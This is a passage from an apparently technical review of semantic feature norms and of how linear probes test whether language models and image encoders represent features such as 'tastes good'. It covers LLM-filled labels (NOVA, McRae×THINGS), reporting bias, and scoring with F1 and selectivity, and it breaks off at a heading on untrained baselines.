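The percentages are shares of all answers, including those for verbs. Lenci and colleagues found the differences in concrete nouns, while the groups gave similar types of features for ideals and emotions. The perceptual type covers taste, sound and touch as well as sight, so the table does not show whether blind people left out visual features in particular. Lenci and colleagues deliberately chose many nouns for things that look striking, such as *zebra* and *banana*, which may have widened the gap.

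These results bear on language models that learn only from text. Lenci, Baroni and Marotta (2012), in *Unseen features*, note that people blind from birth learn to use colour words in practically the same way as sighted people, and that some researchers credit the information in language. A probe for "is yellow" could therefore succeed on a network that has never processed an image. If a text-trained network does badly on perceptual features, part of the reason may be that sighted people's lists are the standard. A user can test this by comparing the network with both the blind and sighted groups in *BLIND*, although the set is small. For other populations, the best check is whether a finding holds for the same concepts in a second set of norms from different people.

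### Merging rules, cut-offs and sample size

Research teams merge and label the same phrases differently. In the McRae norms, "carnivore" is a category and "eats meat" is a behaviour. Kremer and Baroni merged the two into "eats meat" because they thought both conveyed the same information. This turns a taxonomic feature into an attributive one, so a study that excludes taxonomic features would drop "carnivore" from the McRae norms but keep the same information in Kremer and Baroni's. Kremer and Baroni did not merge the German and Italian words for webbed feet, because the German word refers only to the skin between the toes.

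Teams also split answers differently. Devereux and colleagues keep "has a long neck" and add "has a neck", whereas Lenci and colleagues divide it into "long" and "neck". Partly because of this splitting, Lenci and colleagues' sighted participants averaged 10.5 features per concept, compared with 5.0 for the Italian pupils, although speaking aloud and being older may also have contributed. Keeping both the long and short versions of a feature creates overlapping columns. Every concept with "has four wheels" also has "has wheels", so good scores on both are not two separate findings.

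Even for the same 415 concepts and at the same cut-off, the number of features per concept in the McRae norms correlated at only 0.35 with the number in CSLB. Of the 446 McRae features that occurred in at least three concepts, only 341 had a match in CSLB. Some of the remaining 105 may reflect real differences in what participants wrote, and others may express the same idea in different words.

Sample size matters as well. The number of participants needed for a stable list depends on the cut-off and on how many people in the population would mention each feature. If participants answer independently, basic probability gives the chance that a feature reaches the cut-off when 30 people describe a concept:

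| Share of people who would list the feature | Chance of passing a cut-off of 5 | Chance of passing a cut-off of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2% | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 82% |
| 1 in 6 | 58% | 97% |
| 1 in 4 | 90% | over 99% |

With a cut-off of five, thirty participants are enough to capture features that a quarter of people would mention. For features that one in six would mention, passing the cut-off is not much more predictable than a coin toss, and a second group of thirty would often produce a different row. A cut-off of two makes these features stable but moves the problem to rarer ones. This is consistent with Lenci and colleagues' comparison of their sighted participants with the Italian pupils. For the 11 concepts in both studies, 73 of the pupils' 110 concept-feature pairs appeared again. They treat this overlap as a minimum because the two teams also split answers differently.

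A user can measure the instability directly when the files identify individual participants, as those from Kremer and Baroni and from Lenci and colleagues do. The user randomly splits the participants for each concept into two halves, builds a table from each half with the cut-off lowered in proportion, and counts the cells that differ between the tables. Where the files contain only totals, retraining the probes at two or three cut-offs gives a rougher idea, and a conclusion that depends on one particular cut-off isn't safe.

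### Instructions and mental images

Instructions suggest what sort of answer to give. Lenci and colleagues told participants to imagine questions such as what the thing is for, what its parts are and where it can be found, and gave sample descriptions of a trout, a table and eating. In the CSLB study, participants chose the start of each answer from a menu with "is", "has", "does", "made of" and a blank option for anything else. Including "made of" probably encourages people to mention materials when they might not have thought to otherwise.

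Time limits may also affect which kinds of features people list. The English speakers in the McRae study had no limit and spent 40 to 50 minutes on 20 to 24 concepts, while Kremer and Baroni gave their pupils one minute per concept. The English lists had relatively more parts and fewer categories. Kremer and Baroni suggest that most things belong to only one or two obvious categories but have many parts, so extra time mainly adds parts. Without this explanation, the gap could easily be mistaken for a difference between languages.

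Many participants also seem to form a mental image and describe it. In *Perceptual simulation in conceptual combination*, Wu and Barsalou (2009) ran three experiments in which people listed features for nouns and noun phrases. Some participants received neutral instructions, some were told to describe a mental image, and others were told to give word associations. The neutral group produced the same distribution of features as the imagery group, and a different one from the word-association group. For the noun phrases, people also listed visible features more often than hidden ones, such as the seeds inside a whole watermelon. They often mentioned the object's usual surroundings.

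Word association still influences some of what people list. *Emotional words can be embodied or disembodied* describes an experiment in which people gave the first words that came to mind. They answered "hive" to *bee*, apparently because of "beehive", and "automobile" to *car*. To reduce such answers, Lenci and colleagues told their participants not to hurry and not to give the first thing they thought of.

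When people list features by picturing the concept, a probe gets many positive examples for outer parts and typical settings but few for internal parts. An image encoder may score well on these features partly because people were describing what a picture would contain. Users can count how many of the parts in their set are visible and how many are hidden. They can also compare early answers with late ones if the files record the order, as the files from Kremer and Baroni and from Lenci and colleagues do. Features that people mostly give first and that form a common phrase with the concept's name are the most likely to be word associations.

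### Reporting bias in text

Writers also leave out the obvious. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) that how often people write about actions, outcomes or properties does not reflect how common these are in the world. In the word counts they examined, "murdered" was far more frequent than "blinked", although blinking is far more common. A program that used such counts to estimate how often things happen would be badly wrong.

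Language models and static word embeddings learn from text, so they may agree with a norm set because the text and the norms both reflect what people bother to mention. Suppose a probe recovers "has a shell" for *turtle* from a language model, but the model gives little weight to "has skin". The norms have the same imbalance, so the match could be taken as evidence that the model's knowledge is organised like a person's. It could equally mean that the model has picked up people's habits of description, which is a weaker claim.

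People listing features mention some facts that writers usually leave out. A participant who has to fill ten lines about a banana will probably write that it is yellow, whereas someone writing a recipe has no reason to. Norms therefore contain many plain facts that are scarce in ordinary text, and a network that predicts these has done more than copy how often people mention them in writing. The two groups are probably most alike in leaving out very general features, such as having skin or being solid, which neither has much reason to mention.

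Testing the network on true features that people rarely list can help separate the two explanations. Researchers can get the correct answers from feature verification, then compare the network's performance on listed and unlisted features that are equally true. If it does well on both, shared habits of description are a poor explanation for its success. If it does well only on the listed ones, its agreement with the norms may reflect how people talk more than what the network represents.

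### Distinctions without a name

All of these checks start from features that somebody has named. A second norm set, a different population or a lower cut-off can add features, and feature verification can correct which concepts are marked as having them, but a probe still needs a label to predict. An image encoder might separate two species by their gait or the curve of a shell, and a language model might group words in a way that English has no phrase for. If no listed feature matches the distinction, every probe could be accurate and the researcher would still miss it.

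## Filling in the features people did not list

*Seeing What Tastes Good* notes that the McRae norms list teeth as a feature of tigers but not of cats. Omissions like this give a probe false training labels. They also distort its test results, because a probe that correctly predicts that cats have teeth is marked wrong.

The direct way to fill in missing features is feature verification, which asks people whether a feature is true of a concept, as in the yes-or-no step of the Leuven norms. People accept many more features this way than they list. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, note that most participants list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans but for little else. When asked, most agree that it is also true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello. Training a probe on verified rather than listed features can therefore change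 what it has to detect, in this case from long-necked animals to something that giraffes share with bottles.

### Why people rarely check every pair

Asking whether each concept has each feature takes one question per pair, or about 1.37 million questions for the McRae norms. New concepts usually bring new features, and doubling both quadruples the number of questions.

The Leuven norms cover 295 animals and artifacts, for which 1,003 participants supplied about 2,600 features. Four raters then judged hundreds of thousands of concept-feature pairs, according to Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They checked animals and artifacts separately, so nobody judged whether a tiger has wheels or a pillow has fur. As a result, the table contains very few features shared by animals and artifacts.

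### Giving the raters' job to a language model

In *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5*, Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers (2023) asked the same kind of question of Flan-T5 XXL, an open language model from Google. They gave it 597,670 true-or-false questions about the Leuven concepts, including the pairs across animals and artifacts that the human raters had skipped.

To score the answers, they counted a feature as true of a concept only if all four raters had accepted it. Flan-T5 accepted 76% of these true pairs (its hit rate) and 10% of the others (its false-alarm rate). A measure from signal detection theory combines the two:

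d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a hit rate of 93% with a false-alarm rate of 7% gives a d′ of 3. Flan-T5 reached a d′ of 2.11 overall but only 1.48 on animals, where it missed 30% of the true pairs and accepted 19% of the false ones.

Flan-T5 clearly made some errors, such as answering that a horse does not have eyes. It correctly answered "false" to whether a rooster lays eggs, since roosters are male, but Suresh and colleagues count this as a failure because the raters got it wrong. Other disagreements arose from the strict scoring rule, which made a feature false if even one rater rejected it. When the researchers relaxed the rule so that one rater's acceptance was enough, Flan-T5 still accepted 13% of the animal pairs that all four raters had rejected.

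Many of the features that Flan-T5's labels included and the raters' did not are true but uninformative, such as "constitutes a whole", "is smaller than a lorry" and "doesn't have 1000 paws". They may still help relate very different things. In a separate test, people saw a target word and chose which of two other words was closer to it in meaning. The human labels predicted their choices better when both options came from the target's own category, and Flan-T5's labels predicted them better when both were distant from it. The combined labels matched the better set in each case.

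### How NOVA works

In 2025, Suresh and colleagues applied this method to a new set of norms called NOVA (Norms Optimized Via AI). NOVA's 786 concrete nouns include 565 frequent object names from an image dataset, concepts from the McRae and Leuven norms, and some broader and narrower terms such as *vehicle* and *trout*.

Fifty online participants listed features for up to 75 words each. The researchers merged only wordings that were nearly identical, such as "is furry" and "feels furry", and kept "is hairy" separate. This left about 20,000 features, from which they randomly sampled about 8,200.

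Next, 556 participants judged 10,545 randomly chosen concept-feature pairs, with at least five judgements per pair. The researchers used these answers to compare several open language models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o did best when the prompt included two worked examples, but running it on every pair would have cost too much. Flan-T5 did best among the open models, though it answered "true" too often.

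The team therefore used both Flan-T5 and GPT-4o. Out of about 6.4 million pairs, Flan-T5 checked every one that no participant had listed and accepted 534,010. GPT-4o then rechecked the accepted pairs, and the team marked a cell positive only if both models accepted the pair. On the human-judged pairs, this combination did better than GPT-4o alone, with a d′ above 3.

| | Human lists only | After the models filled the table |
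|---|---|---|
| Average features per concept | about 20 | about 700 |
| Features true of only one concept | 78% | 5% |

The second row matters most for probing, which needs features with several positive examples.

### How far to trust the filled cells

NOVA has fewer than five human feature lists per concept, compared with thirty in the McRae norms, because its fifty participants each covered at most 75 words, for a maximum of 3,750 lists. Recruiting more people and merging more synonyms would also have raised the average of 20 features and lowered the 78%, without any language model.

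It is also unclear from the published totals how many pairs GPT-4o rejected when it rechecked Flan-T5's answers. Flan-T5 accepted 534,010 pairs, or 679 per concept. Adding the 20 that people listed gives 699, which matches the reported average of about 700. Either GPT-4o confirmed nearly everything it rechecked, or one of the figures comes from a different stage of the work. Anyone who uses NOVA should count the positives in the files before relying on the second check.

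GPT-4o also received only the pairs that Flan-T5 had accepted. If Flan-T5 wrongly answers that a horse has no eyes, and no participant listed them, the entry stays zero. False positives are also a risk, because false pairs far outnumber true ones. A d′ of 3 is consistent with a false-alarm rate of 7%, but also with a rate of 1% if the hit rate is 75%. Even at 1%, the roughly 5.9 million false pairs would yield 59,000 false positives, or about 75 per concept.

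These estimates may be optimistic, because Suresh and colleagues scored the models only on the 6,122 pairs where every participant gave the same answer. They left out the remaining 40% or so, where people disagreed, because either answer would have matched somebody. This is a sensible way to choose between models, but the d′ above 3 therefore describes the easier pairs. In the earlier Flan-T5 study, d′ for animals fell from 1.48 to 1.11 when a feature needed acceptance from only one rater instead of all four.

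Disagreement on 40% of pairs is surprisingly high, since most random pairs should be plainly false, like an alligator with wheels. Carelessness could account for much of it. If each of five people pressed the wrong key one time in ten, they would disagree on 41% of pairs even if every answer were obvious. But some pairs are a matter of opinion. For *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, two linguistics postgraduates judged whether the adjectives that a language model suggested for 90 nouns described properties of those nouns. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Adding raters would correct careless errors, but it would not produce a correct answer for vague pairs.

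The other evidence for NOVA comes from similarity choices. Thirty-one students judged 1,424 sets of three words. NOVA predicted the majority choice 86.2% of the time, compared with 60.4% for FastText, a program that produces static word embeddings.

The researchers had deliberately picked sets on which NOVA and the human-only table gave opposite answers, so the human-only table matched just 13.8%, and neither figure measures the tables' general accuracy. For example, NOVA places *accordion* closer to *flute*, while the human-only table places it closer to *geyser*. Each concept has about 20 features, most of them unshared, so one accidental overlap could decide such a case. The result is good evidence that NOVA corrects mistakes of this kind. A comparison with CSLB, whose lists are fuller, would be a harder test.

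Similarity also averages over thousands of features, so a table can put *accordion* near *flute* even if hundreds of its cells are wrong. A probe uses one column at a time, so the other features can't compensate for errors in that column.

### McRae×THINGS

*Seeing What Tastes Good* uses fewer features and more concepts. It starts from the McRae features, drops those with fewer than five concepts, and merges close matches such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army", which leaves 278 features. It then asks GPT-4o whether each feature is a common trait of each of the 1,854 objects in THINGS, a database of object concepts with photographs. Every question includes a short definition of the concept so that GPT-4o answers about the right meaning.

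Building the resulting dataset, McRae×THINGS, took more than 515,000 questions and cost $127.64. Five human judgements per question would have cost about $33,000 at the rate NOVA's raters earned.

*Seeing What Tastes Good* gives three examples of how the number of positive concepts grew:

| Feature | McRae norms (541 concepts) | McRae×THINGS (1,854 concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| tastes good | 28 (5%) | 335 (18%) |
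| lays eggs | 39 (7%) | 83 (4%) |
| is dangerous | 121 (22%) | 299 (16%) |

The growth looks smaller in percentages than in counts. "Tastes good" became much more common, as expected if participants rarely bothered to mention it. The other two features grew more slowly than the number of concepts, so their higher counts could come entirely from the added objects. Comparing the two tables on the concepts they share would measure how many missing features GPT-4o restored.

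As a check, the researchers took ten features, one of each type, and tested GPT-4o on the concepts for which McRae participants had listed them. GPT-4o accepted between 94% and 100% of these pairs. This shows that it rarely removes a feature that people listed, but not that the features it adds are correct, since a model that answered yes to every question would score 100%.

GPT-4o also didn't always answer true or false as requested. Some replies contained "sometimes" instead, and the researchers wrote a program to convert each reply to true or false.

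### Norms that GPT-3 wrote

In both NOVA and McRae×THINGS, people came up with the features and language models only judged where they apply. In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen and Hebart (2022) had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, write the features. They showed it three example questions with answers from the McRae norms, then asked for the properties of each of the 1,854 THINGS objects. They repeated this 30 times with different examples and used the number of runs that produced a feature in place of production frequency.

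After Hansen and Hebart removed rare answers, the GPT-3 norms had 11,683 different features and an average of 67 per concept, compared with 36 in the full CSLB files. But GPT-3 was still listing features, so these norms have missing features too. Hansen and Hebart also warn that GPT-3 may have imitated the human lists it was given as examples. If so, it may have left out obvious features, as people do.

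| Dataset | Concepts | Features | Who came up with the features | Who judged the unlisted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven | 295 | about 2,600 | people | four people, with animals and artifacts kept apart |
| NOVA | 786 | about 8,200 | people | Flan-T5, then GPT-4o |
| McRae×THINGS | 1,854 | 278 | people | GPT-4o |
| Hansen and Hebart | 1,854 | 11,683 | GPT-3 | nobody |

The GPT-3 norms predict human similarity ratings well. On 317 shared concepts, they reached a correlation of 0.62, against 0.63 for CSLB and 0.56 for the McRae norms, and they drew on largely the same information. This makes them useful for comparing whole concepts, but they are less suited to testing whether a network represents features that people use. Suresh and colleagues object that language models list facts an ordinary person wouldn't know and often generate false statements.

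### From yes or no to "some" and "most"

Some features are true of only some instances of a concept, such as "brown" for a dog. Verification still requires a single answer for each feature, so what counts as true depends on the instructions. NOVA's human raters had to accept a feature that was sometimes true, but the models' prompt contained no such rule. The McRae×THINGS question is about common traits, which is a stricter standard.

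Herbelot and Vecchi (2016), in *Many speakers, many worlds*, replaced yes-or-no labels with a scale. Three native English speakers labeled every concept-feature pair in the McRae norms "no", "few", "some", "most" or "all". One set of labels for *ape* was "all" for "is muscular", "most" for "is wooly", "some" for "lives on coasts" and "few" for "is blind". A sixth label covered features of the kind as a whole, such as the beaver's role as a symbol of Canada.

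The guidelines let annotators choose "all" even if they could imagine an exception, such as a cat born without eyes, as long as they had never heard of one. If they knew of exceptions, such as albino ravens, they had to choose "most". When they hesitated, they had to choose the weaker label because it keeps the sentence true. For example, "some cats have four legs" is an understatement but still true, whereas "most cats are black" is false.

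These labels let a researcher choose whether a positive example means that all, at least most or at least some members of a concept have the feature. Production frequency cannot replace the labels, because its correlation with them was below 0.3. For example, many people may list "is yellow" for *banana* but disagree about whether it applies to all bananas or only ripe ones.

The three annotators agreed only moderately. At least two chose the same label for 86% of pairs, but one annotator used "all" more than 70% of the time. Average agreement was 0.45 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and ranged from 0.57 for taxonomic features to 0.19 for sounds. The annotators chose "some", "most" and "all" for "explodes" as a feature of *missile*, probably because one thought of missiles that do explode and the others of missiles that could. A probe for a sound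 feature should therefore not rely on one annotator's labels.

The labels also cover only the pairs that people listed. In *Building a shared world*, an earlier paper with the same data, Herbelot and Vecchi (2015) turned the labels into numbers: 1 for "all", 0.95 for "most", 0.35 for "some", 0.05 for "few" and 0 for "no". They also gave unlisted pairs a 0, so "has a tail", which people had not listed for *bear*, had the same value as a feature that no bear has. *Axe* and *hatchet* had a similarity of only 0.50, compared with 0.97 for *ape* and *monkey*. People had listed "has a blade" and "is dangerous" for the axe but not for the hatchet.

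To reduce this problem, Herbelot and Vecchi added a small dataset in which 72 animals have a label for every one of 54 features, including obvious negatives, such as that a cat is not a fish. They then trained a regression to predict the numbers from static word embeddings. Adding the complete dataset raised the correlation with the human labels on McRae animals from 0.42 to 0.67. Part of the gain may come from having more animals to learn from rather than from the corrected zeros.

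### Testing language models on a language model's labels

If GPT-4o supplies the labels, a high score for another language model means that that model's vectors predict GPT-4o's answers. Those answers are often true, but the two models have probably learned from much of the same text and may share its mistakes. If GPT-4o labels "is blind" as true of *bat* because many web pages repeat the myth, a probe on another model could get credit for recovering it. A newer labelling model would probably make fewer plain errors, such as the horse without eyes, but this circularity would remain.

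The problem is most serious when a study compares language models with image encoders, because labels that a model learned largely from text may be easier to predict from text. Language models ranked relatively higher on the Binder ratings, which came from people, than on McRae×THINGS. This is some evidence that McRae×THINGS does not strongly favour language models, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

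GPT-4o also wrote the sentences from which the researchers computed contextual representations for McRae×THINGS. These sentences could reveal the features being probed, for example by calling a banana yellow, so the researchers had GPT-4o write a second set and told it to avoid the concept's positive features. With the second set, the average selectivity of probes on one language model fell only from 44.4 to 43.8 points, so leaked answers explain little of the result.

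A language model's answers also depend on the task. Suresh and colleagues separately used verified features, choices among three words, and similarity ratings to estimate how people relate 30 tools and reptiles. Any two of these estimates shared 72% to 96% of their variance, even though the features came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from English speakers in the United States. Estimates based on GPT-3's answers varied much more from task to task. A table of its true-or-false answers may therefore not match the features it lists or the comparisons it makes between concepts.

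Several checks reduce the circularity. Researchers can choose a labelling model from a different family than the models they test. Requiring two models to agree, as in NOVA, removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors that are common in the text both were trained on. A stronger check is to train probes on the machine labels and test them on human ones, such as NOVA's 10,545 judged pairs or the Leuven ratings. Researchers can also report scores separately for features that people listed and for cells that a model filled. If a language model does much better on the filled cells, it may be matching the labelling model's tendencies.

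Finally, people can check a sample of the new positives in each column. Collecting five judgements on each of 20 new positives per feature, for all 278 features in McRae×THINGS, would cost about $350 at the rate NOVA's raters earned. A sample of 20 is enough to detect a column in which half the new positives are false. If only one in twenty is false, the sample would contain no errors 36% of the time, so a study that relies on a few features should check more new positives for those features.

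## Training and scoring a probe for each feature

Training a linear probe involves many choices, such as which concepts to include and how to score the answers, and even small choices can change the result a lot. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, using different layers raised one language model's score by 14 points, far more than the differences between the study's best networks.

### Selecting concepts and features

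Researchers have to remove ambiguous names such as *tank* before training a probe on static word embeddings, but they can keep these names when using contextual representations, as long as every sentence uses the intended meaning.

The next decision is how many positive concepts a feature needs. Lucy and Gauthier required five, while Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues required 25 in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?* (2015). Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues also dropped attributive features that clearly match a category, such as "has feathers" for birds, which left 7 taxonomic and 13 attributive features. A high minimum makes each score more reliable but restricts the study to very common features, such as colours and sizes. With a minimum of five, it helps to report results separately for features with few positives and features with many.

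### Getting one vector per concept

With static word embeddings, a concept's vector can simply be looked up. For an image encoder, *Seeing What Tastes Good* averages the vectors of the concept's photographs. Language models require more decisions, because they compute a new vector for a word in every sentence and at every layer, or stage of processing. They also split rarer words into pieces called tokens, each with its own vector. Google's Gemma, for example, splits *aardvark* into "aard" and "vark". *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020) sets out the main choices: whether to supply a context, which tokens to average, and which layers to average.

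In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) tested ten language models on 58 word measures, such as concreteness ratings and word frequency. They gave each model the word alone, in a fixed question about its meaning, or in 50 web sentences whose vectors they averaged. Adding context improved the results for all 58 measures, and averaging over sentences worked best. Feature norms may need fewer sentences, since 50 did no better than 10 in *Seeing What Tastes Good*.

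The best tokens and layers depend on the model. *Seeing What Tastes Good* compared several options for Gemma and for DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. The scores below are average F1 selectivity in points (defined later in this section), and higher is better.

| Model | Tokens of the word | Layers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | average of all | 0–6 | 40.1 |
| Gemma | average of all | 18 (last) | 44.9 |
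| Gemma | average of all | 9–18 | 46.6 |
| Gemma | last only | 18 (last) | 48.8 |
| Gemma | last only | 9–18 | 49.8 |
| DeBERTa | average of all | 12 (last) | 31.4 |
| DeBERTa | average of all | 0–4 | 43.9 |
| DeBERTa | average of all | 0–6 | 45.5 |

Gemma works best with later layers and the last token, while DeBERTa works best with earlier layers and an average of all tokens. Using the last token makes sense for Gemma because it processes text from left to right. Its vector for "aard" contains nothing about the "vark" that follows, so only the last token can reflect the whole word. In DeBERTa, every token can draw on the tokens on both sides. However, the study reports no last-token result for DeBERTa, so the difference in layers is better established than the difference in tokens.

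Gemma tokenizes a word differently when no space comes before it. Adding a space before isolated words raised the score of its input layer from 18.8 to 32.8, so a researcher who left it out would have underestimated what the vectors contain.

Probably no single recipe suits every study. Tikhomirova and Wulff never found the highest selectivity in a model's final layer. *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020) cites a finding by Bommasani and colleagues that the best layer depends on the number of sentences, and that later layers do better when there are many.

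Trying more recipes also gives a model more chances to score well. *Seeing What Tastes Good* reports eleven variants for Gemma and three for DeBERTa, but uses only the last layer of each image encoder. It identifies the best recipes on the same dataset it uses for the main comparison between networks. Choosing the recipe on one group of features and comparing the networks on another would be fairer.

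### Fitting the classifier

The usual probe is a logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum of a concept's vector into a probability that the concept has the feature:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A weighted sum of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the probe normally answers "yes" above that point. Training looks for the weights w and the constant b that make this quantity as small as possible:

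−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

Here y is 1 for concepts with the feature and 0 for the others, and the sum runs over the training concepts. The first part grows as the probe gives the wrong label a higher probability. The second part is an L2 penalty, a form of regularisation that discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength.

Because the vectors are long, a probe without regularisation can easily overfit, fitting the training concepts in ways that don't carry over to new ones. With 300 numbers per vector, a linear probe can generally reproduce any labels on up to 301 concepts, even random labels. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 numbers, and McRae×THINGS leaves about 1,480 concepts for training, so a probe on Gemma can fit any feature perfectly.

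In *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*, Quigley (2026) found that a linear boundary could perfectly separate true from false cases for most statements tested in GloVe and word2vec. Quigley treats prediction on held-out words as a separate question. A perfect score on the training concepts is therefore very weak evidence that the vectors encode a feature.

Lucy and Gauthier chose λ separately for each feature by leave-one-out testing. They trained the probe on all concepts but one, recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer for the missing concept, and repeated this for every concept. They averaged the logarithms of these probabilities separately for positives and negatives and added the two averages. For a feature with 5 positives among 515 concepts, each positive counts 102 times as much as each negative. Without this weighting, a penalty so strong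 that the probe always predicts "no" could score well.

However, they describe leave-one-out testing only for choosing λ. Their final scores may include concepts the probe was trained on, which would make the scores too high.

*Seeing What Tastes Good* uses no penalty. When a linear boundary separates the training labels perfectly, an unpenalised logistic regression has no best set of weights, because larger weights always fit slightly better. The fitted weights then depend on when the optimiser stops. This doesn't invalidate the scores, because they come from held-out concepts, but a penalty might have improved them.

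### Testing on concepts the probe has not seen

*Seeing What Tastes Good* tests its probes with stratified five-fold cross-validation, which divides the concepts into five groups with about the same share of positives in each. The probe trains on four groups and predicts the labels of the fifth, and this repeats until each group has been the test set. The study does this twice with different groups and averages the ten scores.

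If researchers also choose λ, they should use only the training groups, so that the test concepts don't influence the probe. Tikhomirova and Wulff chose λ by running a second cross-validation inside each training set.

All sentences about one concept also have to stay in the same group. If some vectors for *tractor* are in the training set and others are in the test set, the probe can recognise the word and repeat its label.

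Cross-validation can't make up for a lack of positives. If a feature has only five positives, each test group contains just one. The F1 score (defined in the next part) for that group is 1 if the probe finds the positive with no false alarms, 0.67 if it finds it with one false alarm, and 0 if it misses the positive. Averaging over repeated splits reduces the effect of how the concepts were grouped, but the evidence still comes from the same five positives.

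### A worked scoring example

Suppose a feature holds for 25 of the 541 McRae concepts. A probe that always answers "no" is right about the other 516, so its accuracy is 95.4%, although it finds nothing. Rubinstein and colleagues leave out accuracy for this reason and report F1, which combines two measures:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

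Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the positive concepts for which the probe answers "yes". F1 is high only when both are high, and the hundreds of correct "no" answers do not affect it.

| Method | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 25 | 95.4% | 0 |
| Random "yes" to 4.6% of concepts | about 1 | about 24 | about 24 | 91.2% | about 0.05 |
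| Always "yes" | 25 | 516 | 0 | 4.6% | 0.09 |
| Probe | 20 | 10 | 5 | 97.2% | 0.73 |
| Same probe, corrected labels | 30 | 0 | 5 | 99.1% | 0.92 |

The probe finds 20 of the 25 positives and produces 10 false positives. Its accuracy is less than two percentage points above that of always answering "no", but its F1 is 0.73, compared with about 0.05 for guessing at the feature's base rate.

The last row shows how much missing features can affect the score. Suppose the 10 false alarms are concepts that have the feature but for which nobody listed it, and all other labels are correct. After the labels are corrected, the probe has 30 hits and no false alarms, so its F1 rises to 0.92 even though its answers haven't changed. If nobody listed the feature for another 10 concepts that have it, and the probe missed them all, it has 15 misses and its F1 rises only to 0.80.

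F1 also depends on the threshold above which a probe's predicted probability counts as a "yes". A probe for a rare feature may give all the positives higher probabilities than the negatives but still place most of the positives below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, its F1 would be low even though it ranks the concepts perfectly. Researchers can check for this by using the training concepts to choose a different threshold.

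### Selectivity

An F1 of 0.50 is more impressive for a rare feature than for a common one. In McRae×THINGS, "tastes good" is true of 18% of concepts and "lays eggs" of 4%, so random guessing at the base rate gives an expected F1 of about 0.18 for the first and 0.04 for the second. *Seeing What Tastes Good* subtracts this expected score from the probe's F1 and calls the difference F1 selectivity. In the worked example, F1 selectivity is 0.73 − 0.05 = 0.68.

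This correction makes features more comparable, but it can't change which network scores highest. The expected score depends only on the labels, so the correction subtracts the same 11.4 points on average from every network in the study.

The term selectivity comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), where it has a different meaning. They tested whether a probe reads information from the vectors or memorises which word gets which label. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them, so a high control score shows that it has a large capacity to memorise. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the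 random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large non-linear one are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the non-linear one is far better at memorising random tags. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about the vectors. Dropout, a common form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not solve the problem.

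Control tasks reveal much less about norm probes, because memorising words does not help with concepts that were absent from training. Hewitt and Liang point out that a control probe can only perform at chance on such words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related criticism, showing that the best strategy for a control task is to look up the labels of known words and give all other words the most common label. With feature norms, this means answering "no" for every held-out concept, which gives an F1 of 0. The chance score calculated in *Seeing What Tastes Good* is therefore almost as informative as training control probes would have been.

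Random labels are still useful for checking how often a probe scores well by chance, especially for features with few positives. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) draws random yes-or-no labels at each feature's base rate. A feature with 25 positives among 541 concepts would usually get between 15 and 35 positives this way, while shuffling the existing labels keeps the number at exactly 25. A researcher can shuffle the labels many times, retrain the probe each time, and count how often its held-out F1 is at least as high as that of the probe trained on the real labels.

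When a probe predicts ratings, subtracting its control score can raise the result. Tikhomirova and Wulff measure success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. Their probes scored between −0.58 and −0.01 on shuffled ratings. A probe with an R² of 0.30 on the real ratings and −0.20 on the shuffled ones therefore has a selectivity of 0.50. Overfitting lowers the score on shuffled ratings, so vectors on which the probe overfits more get a larger boost.

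The choice of score affected their findings about which layers were best. In models that read text in both directions, 30% of the best layers by plain R² were in the last fifth of the model, compared with only 7% of the best layers by selectivity. Studies of ratings should report both scores.

Control scores also depend on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model. So a difference in selectivity between two networks may partly reflect how easily a probe can identify individual words from their vectors.

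A probe for "has claws" could succeed by detecting that something is an animal. Random labels can rule out memorisation and luck, but not this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the target property, which is too strong a conclusion for feature norms.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

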